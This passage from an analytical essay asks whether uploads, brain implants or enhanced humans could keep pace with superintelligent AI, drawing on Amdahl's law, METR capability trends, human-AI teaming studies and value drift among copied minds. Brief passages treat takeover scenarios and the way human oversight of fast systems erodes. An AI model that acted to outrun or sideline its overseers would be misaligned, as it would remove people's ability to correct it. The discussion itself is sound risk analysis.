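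Fast thinkers also have to wait for slow experiments. If a test on an AI model took a day, a team running at a thousand times normal speed would experience the wait as 2.7 years. The extra thinking time would therefore help most with theory.

The plan's biggest problem is that it needs uploads before AGI. According to the memo, even superintelligent AI would need at least six months to produce a human upload, and more likely over a year, because cells take time to grow and the method needs testing on mice first. Everyone else would have to stop improving AI in the meantime, which would probably require a worldwide moratorium. The people in charge would also have to trust the AI that built the uploads, so they would need to have solved much of the safety problem already.

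### Would it speed up AI, and who would control the team?

The worry that uploading research might produce AGI before it produces uploads is less convincing now. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That number is little more than a guess, but the reasoning is plausible, since AI has advanced quickly without any map of a human brain. Lately, AI has helped brain researchers, by tracing neurons for them, more than their work has helped AI.

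The danger from the team itself is harder to dismiss, and it grows along with the benefit as the uploads run faster. At five times normal speed, 20 uploads would do the work of a medium-sized laboratory, which other institutions could probably keep in check. At a thousand times normal speed, the team would experience 19 years between weekly meetings with its supervisors, and it might save the world or take it over before anyone else could decide how to respond.

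Choosing trustworthy people to copy would help only if the copies were accurate. Small chemical changes, such as those caused by common drugs, can alter mood and judgement, and the memo's author thinks an imperfect upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". The author also doubts that even a perfect upload would be more trustworthy than an AI, because developers can inspect and test an AI far more thoroughly. This advantage depends on how well the tests work. People have been judging each other for much longer than they have been testing AIs, but they have no experience of judging someone who has spent centuries inside a computer.

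The members would also have to agree to the destruction of their brains. Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious. If devices replaced someone's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly the same job, the person would behave normally and notice nothing, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that their consciousness could fade away during the process. He is much less sure that the upload would be the same person. Suppose that Dave's brain survives the scan. We would naturally say that Dave is still the man with the body and the upload is a copy. Destroying the brain does not obviously turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it. Those who did not hesitate might be unusually brave or unusually sure of themselves, and such self-assurance would be worrying in someone about to gain so much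 power.

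## Could a human joined to a machine keep pace with a machine alone?

Unlike an upload, a person with an implant would still have a biological brain working at its usual speed. The machine would have to wait for that brain to do some of the thinking if the person was to take any real part. Several writers, including some who are enthusiastic about merging, have concluded that a machine with no human in it must eventually outpace a human joined to one.

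### A trillionth of a trillionth

In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, who directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, estimated that the connections in a human brain together process about 10¹⁶ bits per second. He expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020 and to switch it in a quadrillionth of a second. A handheld device could then process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, and a brain joined to it would supply a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. He predicted that people who feared superintelligent machines would see little difference between such a machine and an advanced cyborg, and would fight both. He also thought it naive to hope that everyone could avoid this conflict by becoming a cyborg, because everyone would have to change at the same rate.

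Single-atom storage did not arrive in 2020, and no computer comes near 10⁴⁰ bits per second, but De Garis could make the same argument with a much smaller ratio. The argument is weakest where it infers the brain's share of the influence from its share of the processing. A container ship's crew supplies none of the power that moves the ship but still decides where it goes. The ratio doesn't show that the brain would have no influence. It also doesn't show how long the rest of the system would have to wait for the brain's decisions, which matters more in a race.

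Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute the same argument to Ray Kurzweil, a more surprising source. He made it in a short article from September 2001, *Response to Stephen Hawking*. Hawking had recommended genetic engineering and direct connections between brains and computers, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil rejected genetic engineering as far too slow but welcomed direct connections, which he hoped to achieve with nanobots. However, he wrote that even this would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades".

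Kurzweil's original gives an end date, around the middle of this century, that the survey leaves out. He expected scientists to finish reverse-engineering the brain within thirty years, or by about 2031, so his two decades seem to run from roughly 2031 to 2050. They also depend on nanobots being ready at the start. If the machines arrive on time but the nanobots are late, hybrids would keep up for a shorter period, and could fail to keep up at all.

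Kurzweil cited Hans Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological. This didn't trouble him, because he regarded machine intelligence as derived from human intelligence and therefore as the next step for a shared civilisation. His reasoning is little comfort to anyone who wants merging as protection, since a machine that wiped out its makers would also be derived from human intelligence.

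Chalmers considered four possible outcomes for people in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, and thought that in the long run it would probably mean replacing the brain, either gradually or by uploading. He was recommending that people go further than an implant, whereas de Garis thought there was no point in merging at all. Chalmers's claim applies only to people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines, so someone content with less could keep their brain.

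### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a similar problem when they speed up one part of a program and leave another part alone. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the slow part limits the gain. Applied to a hybrid, the formula is

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Here f is the share of the work that needs the brain, measured by the time an unaided person would take, and k is how many times faster than a person the machine does the rest.

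Suppose a project would take someone 100 hours, and they must do 10 hours of the work themselves. A machine a thousand times faster than a person does the other 90 hours' work in about five minutes, so the hybrid finishes in a little over 10 hours, 9.9 times as fast as the person alone. A machine a million times faster than a person would save only about five minutes more. With f = 0.1, the hybrid can never exceed ten times human speed, however fast the machine becomes.

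If a machine could do the whole project by itself, it would work at speed k. Dividing k by the hybrid's speed-up gives the machine's lead:

lead = fk + (1 − f)

| Machine's speed (k) | Hybrid's speed, f = 0.1 | Machine's lead | Hybrid's speed, f = 0.01 | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 times | 9.2 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 11 times | 50 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 times | 91 | 11 times |
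| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 times | 100 | 10,000 times |

Suppose a machine works k times as fast as a person. For a hybrid of the two to finish a job within twice the time the machine would take alone, the person can do at most 1/(k − 1) of the work. If the machine is a thousand times faster, that is about 0.1 percent, or 29 seconds of a job that would take the person eight hours. Each time the machine's speed doubles, the person's maximum share falls by about half. A hybrid can keep pace indefinitely, but only if the person does almost none of the work.

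Enhancing the brain would raise the limit. If a drug or an implant made the biological part b times faster, the limit would be b/f instead of 1/f. Doubling the speed of human thought would raise the limit from ten to twenty times human speed, still far short of a thousand. A faster connection between the brain and the machine would help even less, since it would cut only the time spent passing messages.

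The formula leaves out several things, some of which favour the hybrid. It assumes a job of fixed size, but people with faster machines tend to attempt bigger jobs. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about parallel computers in 1988. If ten hours of human decisions are enough for a project of any size, f shrinks as the project grows, and the speedup has no limit. The heads of large organisations already work rather like this, but they know most of what happens below them only from summaries, so they lose oversight as they gain speed.

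The formula also assumes that the brain and the machine take turns, but a person could review one project while machines worked on twenty others. That would increase the hybrid's total output, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for a single urgent decision.

A machine working alone also has to wait for some things. Suppose the 100-hour project includes 10 hours of experiments that nobody can speed up, as well as the 10 hours of human thought. With an extremely fast machine, the hybrid takes 20 hours and the machine alone takes 10, so the machine alone is only twice as fast. Human slowness would therefore matter much less in a chemistry laboratory than in an attack on a computer network.

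On the other hand, the formula leaves out the time it takes to hand work back and forth. The machine has to explain its work and the person has to understand the explanation, which slows the hybrid down.

The table's most important assumption is that the machine can do the person's share of the work. If it can't, only the hybrid can finish the project, however slowly.

### What would the person add?

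Supporters of merging have a good answer to the argument from speed. The hybrid contains the same AI as its rival, so any advance in AI helps both. The person only has to add something the machine lacks, not match it. In principle the hybrid should never do worse than the machine, because the person can always let the machine work alone.

Chess was an early test of people working with computers. In 1998, a year after the computer Deep Blue beat him, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary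 computers, beating grandmasters who had machines of their own. They were skilled at getting the most out of their programs, and Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer could matter more than the player's strength.

Chess programs then improved enormously. The best human players have ratings of a little over 2,800, while the best programs reach about 3,600 on lists of their own, which are not strictly comparable. In the rating system that chess uses, a player who is d points weaker can expect to score

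1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. A gap of 800 points gives about 0.01, or one point in a hundred games. It is hard to see what a human could now tell such a program about a move. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly all games at the highest level end in draws. That might mean the humans add nothing. It might also mean that very good chess always ends in a draw, which would leave a useful human no way to show it.

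Chess suggests that people can still improve a machine's results for some years after it overtakes them, but not indefinitely. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed goal, so a human partner never has to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams fell furthest behind on decision-making tasks and did better when creating something, such as a piece of writing.

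The benefit of pairing people with an AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In an experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent, so the participants would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave them.

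Overruling an AI helps only if the person is right more often than the AI in the cases where they overrule it. As the AI improves, cases where the person's judgement is better become rarer, and probably harder to recognise. That undermines the claim that a hybrid can never do worse than its machine, which holds only if the person knows when not to overrule it.

Nearly all of those experiments used AI that is now very old, so they are better evidence about people than about today's AI. Studies from 2025 used newer systems, but those systems are also far behind current ones.

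- Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well. When the programmers could use AI, they took 19 percent longer. They had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed that it had.
- Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People consulting the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, which was no better than people without them.
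- Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. A single person using AI developed product ideas about as good as those from a two-person team without it. Nobody tested the AI alone.

Supporters of merging could point to the medical study, in which many participants left out important symptoms or misunderstood the reply. A closer link between person and machine might reduce both kinds of mistake. The programmers had a different problem, because they couldn't tell whether the AI was helping them. METR later saw signs that newer tools were speeding programmers up, but by then many were so reluctant to work without AI that the comparison had become unreliable.

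A closer link could even remove a human's ability to catch the machine's mistakes. A reply to Musk in The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces and warns of possible threats. A tiny change to a picture can make some image-recognition systems mistake a person for a bicycle, while a human might notice nothing odd. The guard is useful because human eyes and software make different mistakes. If the software's output reached the guard as a feeling of recognition, the guard might have no independent opinion to check it against.

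People still do some things better than AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR recently asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has improved fastest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to train a model to choose a good research question. For now, this supports joining humans to machines. But nobody has shown that machines will never match human judgement, and an advantage that lasts only until the next few models would do little to protect humanity in the long run.

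Newsroom America also reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, Amdahl's law roughly implies that even if the AI did its part instantly, about half of the original work would still be going at the old speed. Some of that half is human judgement, and some is waiting for experiments to run, which a machine alone would have to do too. METR's estimate is very uncertain. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

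### Tenfold a year

How long the human advantage lasts depends partly on how fast AI is improving. METR measures this with time horizons. To find a model's time horizon, researchers give it tasks of different lengths, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. That is three and a third doublings a year:

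2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

At this rate AI can manage tasks ten times as long every year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the figures in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

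Forecasters have also found the numbers hard to interpret. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this far too cautious, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). November's figure of 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, is quite close to her January forecast.

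A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, not its speed, so it can't serve as k in Amdahl's law. It is better evidence about f. As AI completes longer tasks without help, less of the work needs a person, and the hybrid loses its advantage over the machine alone.

Implants are improving much more slowly than AI. Speech implants have become more accurate since 2023, but hardly any faster. Neuralink's safety trial of its speech implant takes twelve months. If the current trend continues, the length of tasks AI can handle will grow tenfold in that time.

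The two rates measure different things, and AI will probably speed up parts of implant research, such as decoding. But it can't do much to make wounds heal faster or to shorten the wait to find out whether electrodes still work after five years. By Kitamura's formula, if AI ability in general doubled every 3.6 months, an implant that doubled human ability would delay AI's lead by only 3.6 months, less than a third of the time the safety trial takes.

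### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI illustrate the point about timing in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone in 1908 trying to build a cyborg horse that can compete with the Model T Ford. They grant that a horse with enough machinery in it could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but argue that nobody would manage to build one before the racing car, or at about the same time, even with a twenty-year head start. Yudkowsky's comparison of uploading to upgrading a bird uses the same reasoning.

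Even if implants eventually let a person control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

The analogy is persuasive about the order in which things will happen. Developments so far have largely confirmed this order, since machines now do skilled intellectual work and no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. The analogy is weaker as an argument that hybrids never compete. Ocean-going steamships carried sails for much of the nineteenth century because early engines burned a lot of coal and often broke down. The combination was better than either engines or sails alone until the engines improved, and then shipbuilders left out the sails.

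People might also correspond to the driver in this analogy rather than the horse. The engine replaced all of the horse's pulling power, but for about a century the car still needed a driver to decide where to go. If people are like the driver, they could keep an important role however fast the machine became. But a driver doesn't need to be part of the engine, so this is a reason to keep humans in charge of AI, which ordinary controls might achieve, and not much of a reason to put implants in their heads. Driverless cars also suggest that the driver's role is less secure than it used to look.

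### Would it help if AI slowed down?

Slower AI progress would give implant researchers more time, but it would have to be much slower. Suppose an implant that improves healthy people's thinking is ten years away, which may be optimistic. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double 33 times before the implant was ready, though no one should expect the trend to last that long. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, which METR measured between 2019 and 2025, they would double 17 times and grow more than 100,000-fold. If they doubled only once every five years, they would grow fourfold in that time, and the hybrid might have a chance of keeping pace.

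Merging therefore gains little from a modest slowdown, such as a few months of extra testing before each new model. It would need something close to a halt in AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt, and they think human enhancement is worth pursuing alongside it, but not as a replacement. They also worry that if implant research partly revealed how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might be able to use the discovery before anyone could turn it into a working implant.

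Amdahl's law would still limit a hybrid even if AI development stopped completely. If governments froze AI at a level where it worked a hundred times faster than people, a hybrid whose brain did a tenth of the work would still be about eleven times slower than the machine alone. Because the AI would no longer be improving, engineers would have time they don't have now to reduce the brain's share of the work or speed the brain up. How much catching up mattered would depend on how dangerous the frozen AI was. If it was too weak to threaten anyone, people would have no need to match it.

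### Leaving the human out

Companies and armies that use hybrids will notice if the human part is slowing them down. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two examples that were already familiar in 2014. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each decision, and even longer-term investors benefit from being quicker than their competitors. The American military hoped to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop", where they have to order each attack, to "on the loop", where they watch and step in if something goes wrong.

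With f = 0.1 and k = 1,000, a machine alone finishes about a hundred jobs in the time the hybrid takes to finish one. If there is plenty of work and the machine can do it unaided, it makes sense for an employer to keep the human only if the human makes each job about a hundred times more valuable. That might be true of a decision to launch a missile, where one mistake could be catastrophic, but it is unlikely to be true of approving refunds.

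A human can be useful to a hybrid system and still not be worth keeping in it. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose numbers peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer paid for their feed. Likewise, a person in a hybrid might add a little to what the machine can do, but cause delays that outweigh the benefit.

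An employer can dismiss a worker who has an implant and run the machine without a human. The worker might also hand over decisions to the machine voluntarily. Someone who gets better results by accepting the machine's suggestions will soon learn to accept them without much thought, and may still feel in charge long after their judgement has stopped affecting the results.

Unlike Clark's horses, people make the laws. A government could require that a human approve certain decisions and have enough time to think about them. The country's companies and armed forces would then be slower than rivals in countries without such a rule, so the rule would be hard to keep unless those countries adopted it too.

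## Would enhanced humans keep human values?

A person who kept pace with AI would protect other people only if she still wanted to. Enhancement has a large advantage here over specifying an AI's values, because it starts with people who already have human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. But a person can love her family and dislike cruelty without being able to define either, and a better memory wouldn't obviously change that.

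Human values also hold up fairly well under pressure. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that most people who join cults eventually leave, and that large attempts to remake a population often meet widespread resistance, even in unscrupulous dictatorships. They think the values a mind can adopt depend on how the mind works. Enhancement might change how the mind works, so enhanced people's values might be less stable. People could add unfamiliar parts to their brains, hand their thinking over to software, compete with copies of themselves, or edit their own motives. Any of these could cause value drift, a gradual change in what people care about.

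### New parts in the brain

Kevin Warwick, who had electrodes put in his own arm, warned in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003) that cyborgs might act against humanity's interests. His reason, given in *Transhumanism* (2016), is that if a brain is part machine, the centre of its moral decisions is "no longer of purely human form". He considers someone who wears glasses, even glasses with a computer in them, still an independent human being. He asks whether people with part-machine brains would come to regard ordinary humans much as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees.

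As a possible reply, the philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Cyborgs-R-Us* that people are already cyborgs, because human intelligence has always depended on the tools and surroundings they make, and so cyborgs don't threaten human nature. Warwick allows that digital tools may have altered morals a little, but he thinks a change inside the brain is different in kind. His own implant doesn't test this, since it was in a nerve in his arm. He has a good case that something new would affect moral decisions, but not that it would make them worse, since that surely depends on what the new part does.

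*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes an exocortex, a new part for the brain that might leave values unchanged. It would work the same way as the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and would slowly grow together with it. The proposal rests on three assumptions.

The first is that the whole cortex uses variations of one general method, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. Some evidence supports this. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to process images.

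The second assumption concerns attention, which Sotala and Valpola explain by "biased competition". Suppose a dark shape in the garden could be a cat or a bag. The two interpretations compete in the visual areas of the brain. If there is a rustling noise, the areas that handle sound give the cat interpretation some support, so that interpretation wins, and soon most of the cortex is representing a cat. An exocortex that followed the same rules and had enough connections would join this competition. The exocortex and the brain would each sometimes shift the other towards its own interpretation.

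Third, the cortex can already move information from one area to another. Long-term memories first form in the hippocampus and gradually move to the cortex without our noticing. Memories might spread into an exocortex in the same way, over months or years, until the exocortex could take over from an ageing brain.

If an exocortex worked as hoped, it would learn its associations from the person's own experience instead of arriving with its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore think such a person might keep their original values. But good and bad people have the same kind of cortex, so copying its design does not guarantee good values. Motives also depend heavily on older structures deeper in the brain, which an exocortex would not replace. The connection would also have to be enormous. More than 200 million fibres join the two halves of a human brain, about 200,000 times the number of electrodes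 on Neuralink's implant.

The kind of exocortex most likely to preserve a person's values may be the kind least able to keep up with AI. An exocortex that works like a brain would probably share many of a brain's limits. Software that works quite differently might make its user far more capable, but Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that it might also change the user's values substantially.

### Paying others to think

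In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines uploads who rent specialised modules instead of using their own skills. They start with one that does the arithmetic for their accounts, later rent one that puts their thoughts into words, and finally rent one that examines their goals and runs their lives. Each decision makes sense to the upload making it. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient than their competitors and lose out to them over time.

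If the modules are not conscious, the result could be a rich and very complicated society with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom would not mind machines replacing biological people, as long as the machines had experiences and lives that mattered. He also describes a milder outcome in which the workers are conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, perhaps "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship and art helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they might not help an upload pay for its computer.

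Nobody in Bostrom's scenario decides to stop being human. Sotala (2012) makes a similar point in *Technology will destroy human nature*, arguing that human nature depends partly on people not yet being able to do certain things, such as outsource all their thinking. Students who have a chatbot write their essays already outsource some of it. They presumably enjoy the time they save, but in Bostrom's scenario competition takes that time away as well.

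Bostrom considers two replies. The first is that modules might work well only in bundles about as complex as a human mind, because the module that handles language has to fit the one that handles mathematics. This may be true, but he sees no strong reason to expect it. The second is that play and music might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because only a capable mind can spare the resources for them. He suspects that an auditor's certificate would demonstrate ability more efficiently. He argues that nobody should rely on evolution to avoid either bad outcome, though he does not claim that either is likely.

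His preferred remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he thinks the policy would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. This weakens the case for merging as protection from AI, because a world that could tax outsourced thought everywhere could probably also restrict dangerous AI, and people would then have much less need to merge.

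### A hundred rounds of copying

Copying would make such competition much faster. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asks what happens when someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The copy would have to find work and perhaps repay a loan for its hardware. If the lawyer thinks the copy would still find life worth living, she may agree, and keep agreeing as wages fall. Even if most lawyers refused, the few who accepted could fill the whole market, and a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

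Hanson, an economist, expected several values to spread in this way. Uploads would come to see the deletion of a copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. They would lose interest in raising children, since an adult copy can start work at once, and give up any leisure that did not make them more productive. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay their loans.

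Suppose that a fraction p of uploads do not mind deletion, and that for this reason their numbers grow by a factor r relative to everyone else's in each round of copying. Copies inherit the outlook exactly. After n rounds, the group's share of the population is

share = prⁿ / (prⁿ + 1 − p)

If the group starts at 1 percent and gains 10 percent on the others each round (p = 0.01, r = 1.1), it becomes a majority after 49 rounds and reaches 99 percent after 97. At one round a week, 97 rounds take less than two years. In ordinary families, with 25 years to a generation, reaching a majority would take about 1,200 years, and only if children always agreed with their parents. The population's values change without anyone changing their mind, because some people leave more copies than others.

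Real selection could be much harsher. Sotala and Valpola point out that if the best worker in a field is a tenth of a percent better than the second best, every employer may choose to copy the best one. A tiny difference in skill could then produce a difference of many millions in the number of copies.

Hanson expected uploads to keep fairly human motives because he thought people would learn to copy brains long before they understood them well enough to change them much. But employers could still select from the wide variety of existing people. Bryan Caplan, another economist, raised this problem on Econlib (2016) in a criticism of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* ("em" is Hanson's word for an upload). Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how humans behave, yet he expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they would not pick the most robot-like people.

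Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes what could follow if uploads were willing to be deleted. An employer could save an upload when it is most alert, use a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy before it gets tired. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times over. The practice would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of copies whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group. He imagines a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants. This would be a catastrophe for a country of ordinary people, but a superorganism would replace its losses by making more copies.

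The same method could also prevent value drift, because if a copy lasts only a few hours, its values have little time to change. Supervisors could test the saved version thoroughly and then produce as many identical officials or police officers as they liked. Shulman points out that these copies could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

Hanson thought Shulman exaggerated how far this would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argued that copies doing different jobs would learn different things that would be hard to recombine in one mind, so a group that kept all its members identical would innovate slowly. He thought contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same cooperation more cheaply. He expected shared values to hold together teams somewhat larger than today's, but not whole civilisations.

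Uploads might also join their minds. Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, suggests that joined minds would share knowledge so quickly that they would outcompete separate ones, but would lose some of their individuality. An economist joined to a physicist could notice connections that neither would have thought to look for. Joined minds could also trust each other, although two communists might learn only after joining that they disagree because one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

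Sotala and Valpola expect broad, open-ended goals to do best in the long run. A mind that only wants to make more copies of itself has an advantage over one that also wants to protect a particular landmark. Protecting ordinary humans is also a specific goal that takes a lot of resources, so competition would tend to eliminate the goal that made merging attractive.

### Editing oneself

An upload could also change its motives directly. Yudkowsky has argued that a mind that understands what it is doing would normally refuse to change what it cares about. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would turn it down, because he doesn't want anyone to die.

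That works when the pill's effect is large and obvious. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars, which he could give to good causes, to take a pill that makes him only 1 percent less opposed to murder. He might accept, but he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when he considered the next pill. If each edit leaves 99 percent of a person's concern for others, a hundred edits leave about 37 percent. Alexander's solution is to set a binding limit in advance. An upload could do this unusually well by keeping an early copy of itself with the power to veto later changes.

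Shulman expects that if some edits raised productivity at the risk of madness or altered values, uploads facing competition might have to adopt them or lose their livelihoods. Koene (2011), who supports uploading, predicts in *Embracing competitive developments* that some minds will learn to alter their own reward mechanisms, and warns that a mind with no fixed purpose may become nihilistic.

Great power could change people's behaviour even without any editing. Many rulers have been cruel, but ambitious people seek power, so it is hard to tell whether power changed them or only gave them the opportunity. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that students who had just recalled having power over someone were nearly three times as likely as others to draw a letter E on their own foreheads so that it appeared backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power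 makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. A repeat of the experiment at twenty universities, published in 2016, found no such effect. Remembering a time when one had power is also a poor guide to how someone would behave if they were a thousand times faster than everyone else. Ordinary decency developed among people who needed each other's help and feared each other's anger, and nobody knows how much of it would survive in someone who no longer had reason to do either.

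### What brain stimulation does to people

Deep brain stimulation provides the closest thing to direct evidence. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a device sends steady pulses of current through them, usually to control the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that some patients have developed an excessive interest in sex and others have become more apathetic. It is much less clear how common such changes are.

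In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients' answers showed less persistence the second time. Their relatives also reported that the patients had become less likely to think before acting. *Becoming more oneself?*, a later study of brain stimulation, notes, however, that the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this point. Relatives can be wrong too, but a person whose judgement has changed may find it hard to notice the change.

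*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) reported much more positive results. Before surgery, each patient named the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. Patients and their carers rated those characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months after it. Of the 49 patients who finished the study, 27 reported at least one substantial change by six months. Of the 43 changes they reported, 38 were increases in something they valued, and only four patients reported a loss. The carers' ratings were very similar.

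The two studies are compatible, since a man could keep his sense of humour and also become reckless. But neither compared its patients with similar people who had not had the operation. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) notes a general lack of randomised trials. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2016 review, describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35 percent of patients and got worse in another 35 percent. A later study by the same researchers found no change in traits.

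Parkinson's disease makes all this harder to interpret. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that the disease affects parts of the brain involved in emotion, motivation and judgement, and that treatment can have its own side effects. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of carers' experiences, includes interviews in which some patients seemed to return to who they were before they fell ill. In another set of interviews, *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients or relatives described new irritability, impulsiveness or selfishness, which faded within months in some cases but lasted in others.

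Some doctors also use deep brain stimulation to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, where a change in the person may be part of the cure. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* suggests that when the obsessive thoughts recede, patients can act more in line with what they actually want.

Even a device that doesn't stimulate the brain can affect a person's sense of self. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had used an implant that warned them of coming seizures. One woman felt that the device had become part of her, and she was distraught when the company ran out of money and surgeons removed it. Her attachment fits Sotala and Valpola's expectation that a person could treat an artificial part as their own, though it doesn't show that the part would leave their values unchanged.

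So a fairly crude device can make some people more impulsive, while most patients seem to keep what they value in themselves. None of these studies tested how people treat strangers or use power, and all the patients were already ill. Deliberate misuse is a separate worry. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 percent of the researchers interviewed brought up personality and identity, and one feared that someone might maliciously manipulate a patient's personality.

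### The same values in a different person

Enhancement can preserve a person's values without preserving the person. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI might unknowingly end their own lives. Many supporters of merging believe that a person is a pattern of information and can therefore survive a move to new hardware. Schneider replies that a large enhancement changes the pattern, so these supporters need to explain how much it can change before the original person is gone. Someone who pays for an upgrade might be replaced by a very capable successor who remembers her childhood.

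Philosophers disagree about even the simplest case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which slightly more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The question is harder when minds merge. If Albert and Bob become a single mind that remembers both their lives, it may feel that it is both of them, but under some theories of identity it would be a new person.

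Whether the protector is still the original person need not matter to the people being protected, as Sotala and Yampolskiy noted of uploads. But a plan that requires volunteers still has to take the question seriously.

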